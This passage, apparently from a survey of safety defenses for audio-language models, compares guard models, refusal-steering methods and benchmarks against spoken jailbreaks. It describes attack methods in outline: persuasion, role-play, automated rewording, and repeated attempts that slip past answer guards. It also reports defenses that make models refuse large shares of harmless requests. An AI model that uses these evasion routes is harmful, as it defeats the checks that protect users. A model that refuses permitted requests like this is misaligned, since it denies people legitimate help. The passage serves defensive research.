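Accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. On AudioSafetyBench, the researchers' own benchmark, average accuracy was 0.866 with every threshold set to 0.5. It stayed above 0.8 with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, but fell to 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9.

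### What the accuracy figures measure

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on three parts of AudioSafetyBench and four outside benchmarks. Its accuracy averaged 0.871, compared with 0.740 for Gemini 3 and 0.672 for GPT-Audio, two commercial models prompted to act as judges.

For recordings with speech, a judgment counted as correct only if it was right about both the voice and the content. The table shows the content score and this combined score separately, and leaves out the part of AudioSafetyBench without speech.

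| Test set | AudioGuard, combined | Gemini 3, combined | TextGuard, content only | Gemini 3, content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| AudioSafetyBench, generated voices | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| Outside set, spoken unsafe prompts | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.723 |
| Outside set, edited audio | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.902 |
| Outside set, mixed attacks | 0.743 | 0.680 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
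| Outside set, engineered audio attacks | 0.953 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

AudioGuard's largest lead comes from recognizing voices. On the speech part of AudioSafetyBench, Gemini 3 judged the content about as well as TextGuard but usually got the speaker wrong. The task included naming celebrities from their voices, which a commercial model may avoid. Averaged over the six sets, content accuracy was 0.917 for TextGuard and 0.885 for Gemini 3, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures.

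Some of the figures also conflict. AudioGuard scored 0.913 combined and 0.862 for content on the spoken unsafe prompts, but a combined score can't be higher than either of its parts. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini 3 took 3.2. The researchers ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor and reached Gemini 3 over the internet, so the difference includes network delay. Two open audio models, Gemma 3n (0.8 seconds) and Audio Flamingo 3 (1.0 seconds), were faster than AudioGuard but much less accurate.

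Kang and colleagues made TextGuard better at checking speech by passing training text through a text-to-speech program and then through speech recognition, so that it learned from transcripts with realistic errors and missing punctuation. This raised its accuracy from 0.902 to 0.936 on the speech part and from 0.932 to 0.959 on the generated voices, removing more than a third of the mistakes in each.

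TextGuard's labeled training examples were all in English, but its F1 score improved in all 17 languages tested. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. The gain was larger in English, where the score rose from 0.66 to 0.86, than in the other 16 languages, where the average rose from 0.47 to 0.62.

A score of 0.62 is still low. A guard that flagged every recording would score 0.67 if the measure covers a choice between safe and unsafe and half the recordings are unsafe, as in the English content set. Each translation in the test was in a single language, so the test didn't cover code-switching, and it included no language from sub-Saharan Africa.

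The outside benchmarks include jailbreaks, but Kang and colleagues give no separate figures for role-play or persuasion, so it is unclear how well AudioGuard handles either. They also tested the guard as a classifier without an audio-language model behind it, so they report no attack success rate. High benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide here, as it was for VoiceSHIELD-Small in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

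### What a transcript loses

A transcript leaves out how the words are spoken and any sound that isn't speech. A recording of gunfire may produce no transcript, so AudioGuard needs its sound path. On recordings without speech, AudioGuard's accuracy was 0.876, compared with 0.749 for Gemini 3.

A transcript omits how a request was spoken. This sometimes helps, because a guard that reads the transcript treats a panicked fraud request like a calm one. That may be why the text check mattered most in Qian and Li's defense. The omission is harmful when the speaker's voice should change the answer, as with the angry speakers in *VoxSafeBench*.

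Speech recognition errors can hide the harmful words. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (February 2026) measured how much this matters for judging conversations. They made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 safe synthetic conversations, which were 3 to 10 turns long. Each version had one unsafe turn, in one of eight categories and at one of five severity levels. In a check on 100 unsafe versions, people flagged 97 percent as unsafe, but they also flagged 15 percent of the safe conversations.

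The researchers asked six audio-language models and a text-only Llama model to rate each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Let $s_0$ be a judge's average rating for the safe originals and $s_i$ its average for severity level $i$. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,5\}} (s_0 - s_i)$$

Sensitivity is the smallest drop in the judge's rating across the levels of unsafe content. A sensitivity near zero means that the judge barely distinguishes at least one of those levels from safe conversation.

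| Judge | Input | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Exact transcript | 0.457 |
| Llama | Transcript by Whisper-Large | 0.282 |
| Llama | Transcript by Whisper-Base | 0.288 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Exact transcript and audio | 0.280 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Exact transcript and audio | 0.231 |
| MERaLiON | Audio only | 0.229 |

Whisper-Large got about 2 percent of the words wrong in the unsafe turns, yet Llama's sensitivity fell by more than a third. It fell no further with Whisper-Base, which got 5 percent wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a judge often depends on a few revealing words, so which words are wrong matters more than how many. The same problem occurs with code-switched speech, but here the speech is clear English.

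Access to the audio didn't reliably solve the problem. Qwen2-Audio had almost the same sensitivity with a transcript alone (0.229) as with a transcript and audio. Audio Flamingo 3 did much worse with audio alone (0.154). Audio helped Gemini 2.5 Flash in one respect, raising the share of severity-level pairs it ordered correctly from 40 percent with a Whisper-Large transcript alone to 80 percent with both. With an exact transcript, it ordered every pair correctly.

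The position of the unsafe turn also affected some judges. Llama's sensitivity differed by an average of 0.31 depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. A guard that reads the whole call could react differently to the same request at the start and at the end. Checking each turn separately might help.

These figures are only a rough guide to how well the judges would work as guards. The conversations contained insults, threats, deception and similar content but no jailbreaks, and a lower rating doesn't necessarily lead a system to block anything. The wording of the judge's instructions changed sensitivity by up to 0.4. In a separate comparison of all six audio judges, Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity with a transcript and audio was -0.114 instead of 0.231, so the ranking of the audio judges isn't stable.

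### Why checking the answer can help

An attacker can disguise a request, but the attack succeeds only if the answer contains harmful help. If someone hides a fraud request inside a story, an input guard has to recognize the story's purpose. A guard that checks the answer may have an easier task, because a useful answer has to explain how to carry out the fraud, even within a story. When the model answers in text, the answer guard also avoids speech recognition errors.

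*JALMBench* tested this on 12 audio-language models with 246 harmful requests, spoken plainly and under eight attacks. Two of its five defenses, LLaMA-Guard 3 (an open classifier) and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service, are answer guards. The other three, AdaShield, FigStep and JailbreakBench, are written instructions to refuse harmful requests. The researchers adapted these to audio from versions written for text models or models that take images.

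The table gives averages over the 12 models. The last column shows usefulness, measured as accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge.

| Defense | Plain requests, attack success rate (%) | Persuasion (%) | Automated rewording (%) | Average, plain and eight attacks (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 90.4 | 96.2 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
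| LLaMA-Guard, on answers | 0.4 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| Azure, on answers | 12.6 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| JailbreakBench instruction | 11.9 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| FigStep instruction | 9.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| AdaShield instruction | 9.4 | 57.2 | 75.9 | 34.1 | 34.0 |

LLaMA-Guard blocked nearly every unsafe answer to a plain request but fewer than a tenth of the successful persuasion attacks. Azure did worse on plain requests, perhaps because it checks only for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Help with bank fraud doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. AdaShield was the most effective against persuasion, which still succeeded on more than half of the requests.

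*JALMBench* classifies automated rewording as an attack made for audio, but in the version that produced these figures, a language model revises the wording and a synthetic voice reads the result. The benchmark's most successful attack is therefore semantic, and a perturbation-based defense would have no perturbation to remove.

The benchmark reports an average safety gain of 11.3 percent from its defenses. Its own table shows a slightly better result, with the five drops in average attack success rate averaging 14.3 percentage points. Its tables also label several of the other attacks inconsistently, so its breakdown of the defenses' effects on those attacks is unreliable.

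### Repeated attempts and missing requests

The persuasion result looks worse than it would for a single attempt. The attacker could try 40 versions of each request, and the attack counted as a success if any version worked. Suppose a guard catches each unsafe answer with probability $c$, and $k$ of the versions draw an unsafe answer. If the guard's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one answer gets through is

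$$1 - c^k$$

If a guard catches 90 percent of unsafe answers and its mistakes are independent, an attacker would still succeed on 65 percent of requests when 10 versions of each request get an unsafe answer from the model. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because answers to the same request resemble each other, but a low miss rate on single answers still doesn't protect against someone who can keep trying.

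Guards do increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. For requests where persuasion still succeeded, it took an average of 18.9 attempts with Azure, compared with 12.7 without a defense and 14.7 with AdaShield. LLaMA-Guard more than doubled the average number of attempts across three attacks that rely on repetition. A service could count blocked answers to identify persistent attackers and restrict their accounts, but *JALMBench* didn't test this.

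The answer guards also had limited information. LLaMA-Guard received a placeholder instead of the request, so it judged each answer out of context. The researchers had tried to transcribe the requests, but speech recognition failed on some heavily edited attack audio. Semantic spoken jailbreaks use clear speech, so a guard could usually check both the transcript and the answer. *JALMBench* doesn't test that combination or compare answer guards with input guards.

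The usefulness figures are too favorable to answer guards. LLaMA-Guard lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but a guard has almost no reason to block a multiple-choice answer about the seasons. The benchmark doesn't report how often harmless questions on sensitive topics are refused, such as a bank employee asking how a common scam works. An answer guard might well block the answers to some of these.

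The instructions clearly reduced usefulness, especially in weaker models. With AdaShield, accuracy fell from 36.0 to 9.7 percent on the open model DiVA, but only from 87.0 to 85.7 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average success rate of attacks on Gemini fell from 61.7 to 20.7 percent. An instruction may therefore give a capable model much more protection for each correct answer lost than it gives a weaker one.

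A guard that checks only the words of an answer may miss harm that depends on who is asking, such as advice that would be fine for an adult but dangerous for a child. To catch this, it would also need information about the speaker's voice, which AudioGuard's rules can use.

Speech also creates a timing problem, because a voice assistant usually starts talking before it has finished composing its answer. A guard that waits for the full text delays the conversation, while one that checks as the assistant speaks may interrupt only after the user has heard something harmful.

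### What developers say about their voice products

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a family of voice models, released in July, that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI checks both inputs and generated outputs during the conversation. If the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call. The card doesn't specify whether the input check uses the audio, a transcript or both, so it is unclear whether that check could consider how the words are spoken.

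OpenAI also runs checks on the voice models it sells to developers. Its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Realtime-2 in May. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, classifiers monitor sessions on that service and can halt conversations that violate its harmful content rules, and developers can add their own guardrails.

Google's published description of its voice model is less specific. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card from March, lists the content the company's policies prohibit and the kinds of safety evaluation it ran. The card doesn't mention a check on audio, transcripts or answers, but it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for mitigations, so the omission isn't evidence that the product has no guard.

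Only OpenAI's card for GPT-Live gives safety scores for speech. On difficult prompts from real users about illicit behavior, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for the model behind the earlier Advanced Voice Mode. On synthetic spoken prompts, the scores were 0.97 and 0.63. OpenAI built the tests around cases where its older models had done badly or seemed likely to, which probably exaggerates the improvement.

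The card doesn't compare results with and without the guards, so readers can't tell from the scores how much the guards contribute. OpenAI's red teamers, people who look for ways to make a model misbehave, tested the models with the system-level protections turned off. Their tests covered scams, manipulation and audio perturbations, and OpenAI reports that its fixes were robust in follow-up rounds. It gives no attack success rates for these tests and no rate of refusals for benign requests.

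## Teaching or steering the model to refuse by meaning

Guard models leave the audio-language model unchanged and try to catch its mistakes. Developers can also change the model so that it refuses to help with bank fraud whether the caller asks plainly, tells a story, sounds panicked or speaks German. It still has to help a panicked German speaker who wants to block a stolen card.

### An objective defined by meaning

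Adversarial training starts with a recording and searches for the most damaging small change to it. Training by meaning would start with an intent, such as getting help with fraud, and search for the most damaging way to express it. Let $H$ be a set of harmful intents and $B$ a set of harmless intents that sound similar. Let $V(m)$ contain every recording that expresses intent $m$, in any wording, delivery or language. The objective is then

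$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \in H}\left[\max_{x \in V(m)} L(f_\theta(x),\, y_{\text{ref}})\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{m \in B}\left[\max_{x \in V(m)} L(f_\theta(x),\, y_{\text{help}})\right]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse even the most effective version of a harmful request. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains it to give a helpful answer $y_{\text{help}}$ to even the most suspicious-sounding version of a harmless request.

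The search inside the brackets is much harder here than for perturbations. A program can easily check the size of a perturbation, but Tramèr and colleagues' proof suggests that checking whether a story and a plain question have the same intent is as hard as detecting the harm. In practice, a developer has to replace $V(m)$ with a finite set of examples and hope that the model generalizes to the rest.

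None of the methods below carries out the full search. Alexos and colleagues trained their model toward refusals, as in the first term, but varied only the perturbation. Other methods try to strengthen a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the model has already learned.

### Separating harmful and harmless requests

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, found that harmful and harmless questions were mixed together in Qwen-Audio's internal vectors. They fine-tuned three models to rearrange such vectors, an approach called representation reshaping. A penalty limited how far training could move the weights. Without it, all three models refused more harmless questions, with no significant gain in safety.

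The researchers report that their method makes the model at least as safe as competing training methods do, while raising refusals of harmless questions by only 0.88 percent on average. They tested questions in text, in audio, and in audio with text. These tests show whether refusal carries over between forms of input, but not whether the model still refuses a harmful request when it is disguised.

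The method also seems to need a fair amount of data. When *SARSteer* repeated it on Qwen2-Audio with 100 training examples instead of about 2,100, the attack success rate on one set of audio jailbreaks rose from 48.8 to 54.0 percent.

Spoken examples of harmful requests are expensive to collect. *SEA* (2025) addresses this by training on synthetic embeddings, artificial vectors that stand in for an encoder's output for real input. This could teach the model to refuse by meaning if the artificial vectors resemble those produced by real stories, accents and languages. The two comparisons of audio defenses discussed here leave out SEA, so they can't show how well it would work against semantic spoken jailbreaks.

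### Adding a refusal direction while the model runs

*SARSteer* leaves the weights alone. It computes a steering vector in advance and adds it to the model's internal vectors whenever the model runs. To find this vector, the researchers play the model 100 harmful spoken requests, each with a short written instruction. They then repeat the requests with a written refusal added to the instruction. At each layer, the steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

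$$v = \mu_{\text{with refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

Adding $v$ to every input would make the model refuse harmless requests too. The researchers therefore find the ten directions along which the internal vectors for 100 harmless requests vary most. With these directions as the columns of $U$, they remove the part of $v$ that lies along them and add a small multiple of the rest:

$$v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,v, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_\perp$$

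The method applies the same push to every request, harmful or not, so it works only if the push changes answers to harmful requests much more than answers to harmless ones.

To test this, the researchers made 250 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one about forging a bank statement and one about getting an official copy. They report a balanced refusal rate, the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused. On Qwen2-Audio, SARSteer cut the attack success rate from 51.6 to 10.8 percent and raised the balanced rate from 70.2 to about 80 percent. With a balanced rate of 80 percent, the model could still be refusing anywhere from none to 40 percent of harmless requests.

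The most relevant test reworded requests automatically and used a synthetic voice to read them aloud. On Kimi-Audio, the attack succeeded on 29 of 50 requests without a defense and 5 of 50 with SARSteer. That is a large improvement, but with only 50 requests, the true success rate with SARSteer could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4 to 21 percent.

The tests of delivery provide very little evidence, because only 2 of the 150 recordings succeeded even without a defense. These tests covered an unusual accent, louder emphasis and laughter, with 50 recordings of each. None of the study's experiments varied the language.

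### Whether speech can supply the direction

SARSteer argues that internal vectors from speech can't support safety steering, and that the refusal signal has to come from text. It bases this on two steering vectors computed by comparing groups of spoken requests. The first is the average for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. The second is the average for harmful requests that the model refused minus the average for those it answered.

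The table gives attack success rates on the harmful half of the paired requests.

| Model | No defense (%) | SARSteer (%) | Harmless minus harmful speech (%) | Refused minus answered speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 10.8 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 10.0 | 72.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 5.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 30.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 |

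The first speech vector made all five models less safe, but this is weak evidence that speech can't be used for steering. Adding "harmless minus harmful" moves a harmful request toward the harmless ones, which the model normally answers. Foo and Lee added the opposite vector, harmful minus harmless, and Qwen2.5-Omni became more likely to refuse. The increases in the table are what one would expect if the direction works but has the wrong sign.

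The second vector points toward refusal, so its failure on four of the five models is better evidence for the claim. It may have failed because the refused and answered requests differed in topic as well as in the model's response. On Voxtral-Mini, however, the vector lowered the attack success rate more than SARSteer did.

*AOR-Bench* also found that a vector computed from speech can affect refusal. It subtracted the difference between refused and answered recordings from the internal vectors of three models, including Qwen2-Audio. The models then refused fewer harmless requests, but also fewer harmful ones, and the overall balance got worse. This is weaker evidence than an increase in refusals would be, because a general disturbance to the model could also reduce refusals.

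Foo and Lee found that a text-derived direction worked almost as well on speech as a speech-derived one, so a strict division between the two is implausible. SARSteer's own vector isn't purely textual either, since both of the averages it compares include the harmful speech. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that comparing groups of spoken requests can give an unreliable steering vector, and that a written refusal sometimes gives a better one.

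The advantage of the written refusal was small on the newer models. The published balanced rates imply that SARSteer lowered the share of harmful requests that two of them refused, from 43 to 39 percent for Voxtral-Mini and from 92 to 90 percent for Qwen3-Omni. The attack success rate still fell on both, so some answers must have become less harmful without becoming refusals.

### Text directions in images and video

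D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction found using text alone works on images and video. At most layers of three image-and-text models, strengthening this direction increased refusals more for unsafe images than for safe ones. But with the direction strengthened at one particular layer, Google's Gemma 3 refused 96.4 percent of the safe images.

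The researchers traced this problem to a component that images share whatever they show. It happened to point toward refusal, so the steering treated almost any image as dangerous. They estimated the component by averaging the internal vectors for randomly colored images, $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, and subtracted it. If $d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the remaining signal is

$$c = (h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) \cdot d$$

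The method pushes the internal vector along $d$ only when $c$ is positive. The size of the push is the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for text requests the model accepted and one for those it refused. That distance doesn't depend on $c$ alone, so a request that barely crosses the threshold can get as large a push as one far above it. The method's ability to leave harmless inputs unchanged thus depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

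The researchers report a 59.4 percent gain in refusals on a test of video jailbreaks with Qwen3-VL. They didn't test speech, so we don't know whether the correction protects against spoken role-play, emotional delivery or code-switching. It might still be useful for audio. If ordinary speech shares a component that points toward or away from refusal, a developer could try to estimate it from neutral recordings without collecting harmful speech.

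### A protective signal in the recording

ALMGuard, which adds a fixed signal $u$ to every recording to trigger refusals, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a small change to the waveform can't help against a semantic jailbreak. A simplified version of its aim is

$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{harmful}}\left[L(f_\theta(x+u),\, y_{\text{ref}})\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{harmless}}\left[L(f_\theta(x+u),\, y_{\text{help}})\right]$$

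This resembles a perturbation attack with a refusal as the target instead of an agreement. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

In principle, the signal could stop a fraud request told as a story in clean speech, because it changes the vectors that reach the language model and so can change the answer. But harmless requests carry the same signal. To refuse the fraud request and still answer harmless ones, the model must already represent the difference between them, and the signal must make it act on that difference.

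ALMGuard needs its small added signal $u$ to affect the model, while an invariant encoder is meant to ignore small changes to the audio. If a perfectly robust encoder ignores $u$, the language model receives the same vectors as it would without ALMGuard. A developer who wanted both defenses would have to exempt $u$ from the encoder's training or add the protection after the encoder.

ALMGuard is therefore an exception to the claim that only changes to the language model can help, but it is consistent with the argument about invariance. Whether it works on semantic attacks is a separate question that has to be settled by experiment.

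### The defenses on disguised and multilingual requests

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on Qwen2-Audio. They used general audio jailbreaks from AJailBench, disguised and multilingual requests from *JALMBench*, and conversations between several speakers from SACRED-Bench. A classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe. The last column shows how much each defense changed the benign refusal rate, measured on spoken versions of safe requests designed to provoke needless refusals. Without a defense, that rate was already 36.8 percent.

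| Defense | Unsafe, general set (%) | Unsafe, disguised and multilingual (%) | Unsafe, several speakers (%) | Change in benign refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Representation reshaping | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| Written instruction to refuse | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
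| Transcribing the speech first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

ALMGuard didn't lower the rate of unsafe answers on any of the three sets. SARSteer lowered it on all three, but the model then refused about 78 percent of the safe requests, far more than SARSteer's own tests suggested. The ten directions SARSteer protects came from one collection of harmless requests and may not cover other kinds.

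These results deserve caution because Liao and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. They used only one model and retrained the other defenses on their own data, which may not have suited those defenses. Some results on the middle set were also surprising, since even a written instruction to refuse harmful requests raised the rate of unsafe answers from 16.7 to 27.0 percent. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that ALMGuard reliably stops semantic attacks, but an independent test on more models could change that assessment.

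### Using a risk signal inside the model

AEGIS, the method in the last row, builds on a measurement by Liao and colleagues on six models. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the internal vectors for harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers from those for harmless recordings. The classifiers separated the two groups better in the middle and later layers, but the models' tendency to begin a refusal stayed near zero. Liao and colleagues conclude that the models retain information about risk but fail to turn it into a refusal.

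The low tendency to refuse is unsurprising, because the recordings were chosen from those the models had failed to refuse. The classifier's success is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models recognized harm. A conversation designed as an attack may differ in form from an ordinary harmless question, and a classifier could learn that difference.

AEGIS turns the classifier into a switch. A small network reads an internal vector from a middle layer and gives a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, trained adapters change the vectors in later layers:

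$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell(A_\ell(h_\ell))$$

Here $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are small matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The system increases $\alpha$ until the model meets a preset refusal criterion. AEGIS is in effect a guard model inside the audio-language model, so a false alarm from the switch will likely cause a needless refusal.

When Liao and colleagues left the adapters on for every request instead of using the switch, Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on benign requests rose by 21.9 points rather than 5.3, with little difference in safety.

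Across six models and three test sets, AEGIS reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9 to 0.4 percent when its training included examples from the same test collection. Without those examples, the rate was 2.6 percent. The reduction was smaller in some cases. On Voxtral-Small, unsafe answers to disguised and multilingual requests fell only from 22.8 to 13.2 percent without training examples from that collection.

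Needless refusals rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points in the first setting, an increase the researchers call marginal. On Voxtral-Small, the refusal rate for safe requests rose from 3.2 to 10.9 percent. These requests were single synthetic readings, so the test can't show whether the defense also makes the model refuse harmless conversations that take the same form as the attacks. Feng and colleagues' test has the same limitation for role-play.

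### When the background changes the meaning

A request's meaning can also depend on sounds other than its words. *AOR-Bench* combines spoken lines that seem harmful with background sounds that make them harmless, such as the noise of an emergency response. In a check on 50 samples, people judged 92.0 percent of the lines harmful on their own and 95.3 percent harmless with the background.

The 12 models in the study refused between 17.8 percent (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the harmless combinations. Both of these models refused about 83 percent of the same lines without the background (calculated from the published scores), so they differed mainly in how they responded to the added sound. Qwen2-Audio may have used the background to judge the speaker's intent, or the background may have made the words harder for it to follow.

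A written description of the background reduced needless refusals on every model. Asking a model to reason about the whole scene before answering also cut the rate, from 43.0 to 18.0 percent for GPT-Audio and from 31.2 to 5.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Those figures cover only harmless recordings, so they don't show whether the same reasoning would make a model easier to fool, for instance if an attacker played a reassuring background behind a harmful request.

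Written safety instructions had the opposite effect, as did the defensive prompt in Feng and colleagues' comparison. The instructions raised the refusal rate for benign requests to as high as 100 percent.

### How harmless training can undo refusal

Refusals trained into a model may not last. Roh and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data depends heavily on which data is used. They measured how close each harmless spoken question was to a set of harmful requests, then trained Kimi-Audio on different quarters of the collection.

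| Harmless speech used for fine-tuning | Unsafe answers afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.62 |
| Random quarter | 5.38 |
| Quarter closest to harmful requests, by the model's own encoder | 58.08 |
| Quarter closest in the meaning of the words | 87.12 |
| Quarter farthest in the meaning of the words | 3.27 |

With a different collection of harmless questions, the rate reached 71.15 percent. Random selection wasn't reliably safe either, since training on a random three-quarters of the first collection raised the rate to 32.69 percent. The loss of safety wasn't simply a general decline in ability, since a Kimi-Audio version that had also become much less safe lost only 5.3 points of accuracy on a reasoning test in a separate check.

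The second term of the objective for training a model to refuse by meaning uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the kind of data that did the most damage here. If a developer trains the model to answer these requests without also training it to refuse their harmful counterparts, the model may become more willing to answer the harmful ones too. Developers probably need to keep both terms throughout training, including when they later adapt the model to a new task.

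Testing the model only with written requests could miss the problem, because the effect of fine-tuning depended on the model and the form of the data. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 on spoken versions of a selected quarter of the questions, unsafe answers to spoken requests rose from 7.69 to 20.19 percent. Training on transcripts of the same questions lowered them to 2.12 percent. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage (16.35 percent unsafe answers) than the speech (9.42 percent).

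Choosing harmless data far from harmful requests protected Audio Flamingo 3 in every test and usually protected Kimi-Audio. It worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni, where unsafe answers still rose from 0.19 percent to between 1.73 and 10.77 percent. For a model like this, Roh and colleagues recommend their written system prompt instead.

The experiments on SARSteer and AEGIS didn't include fine-tuning the model after adding the defense. A steering vector computed before fine-tuning might no longer fit the changed model, but recomputing it would be quick. SARSteer took 266 seconds to set up on Qwen2-Audio, compared with 1,145 seconds for representation reshaping on the same 100 examples.
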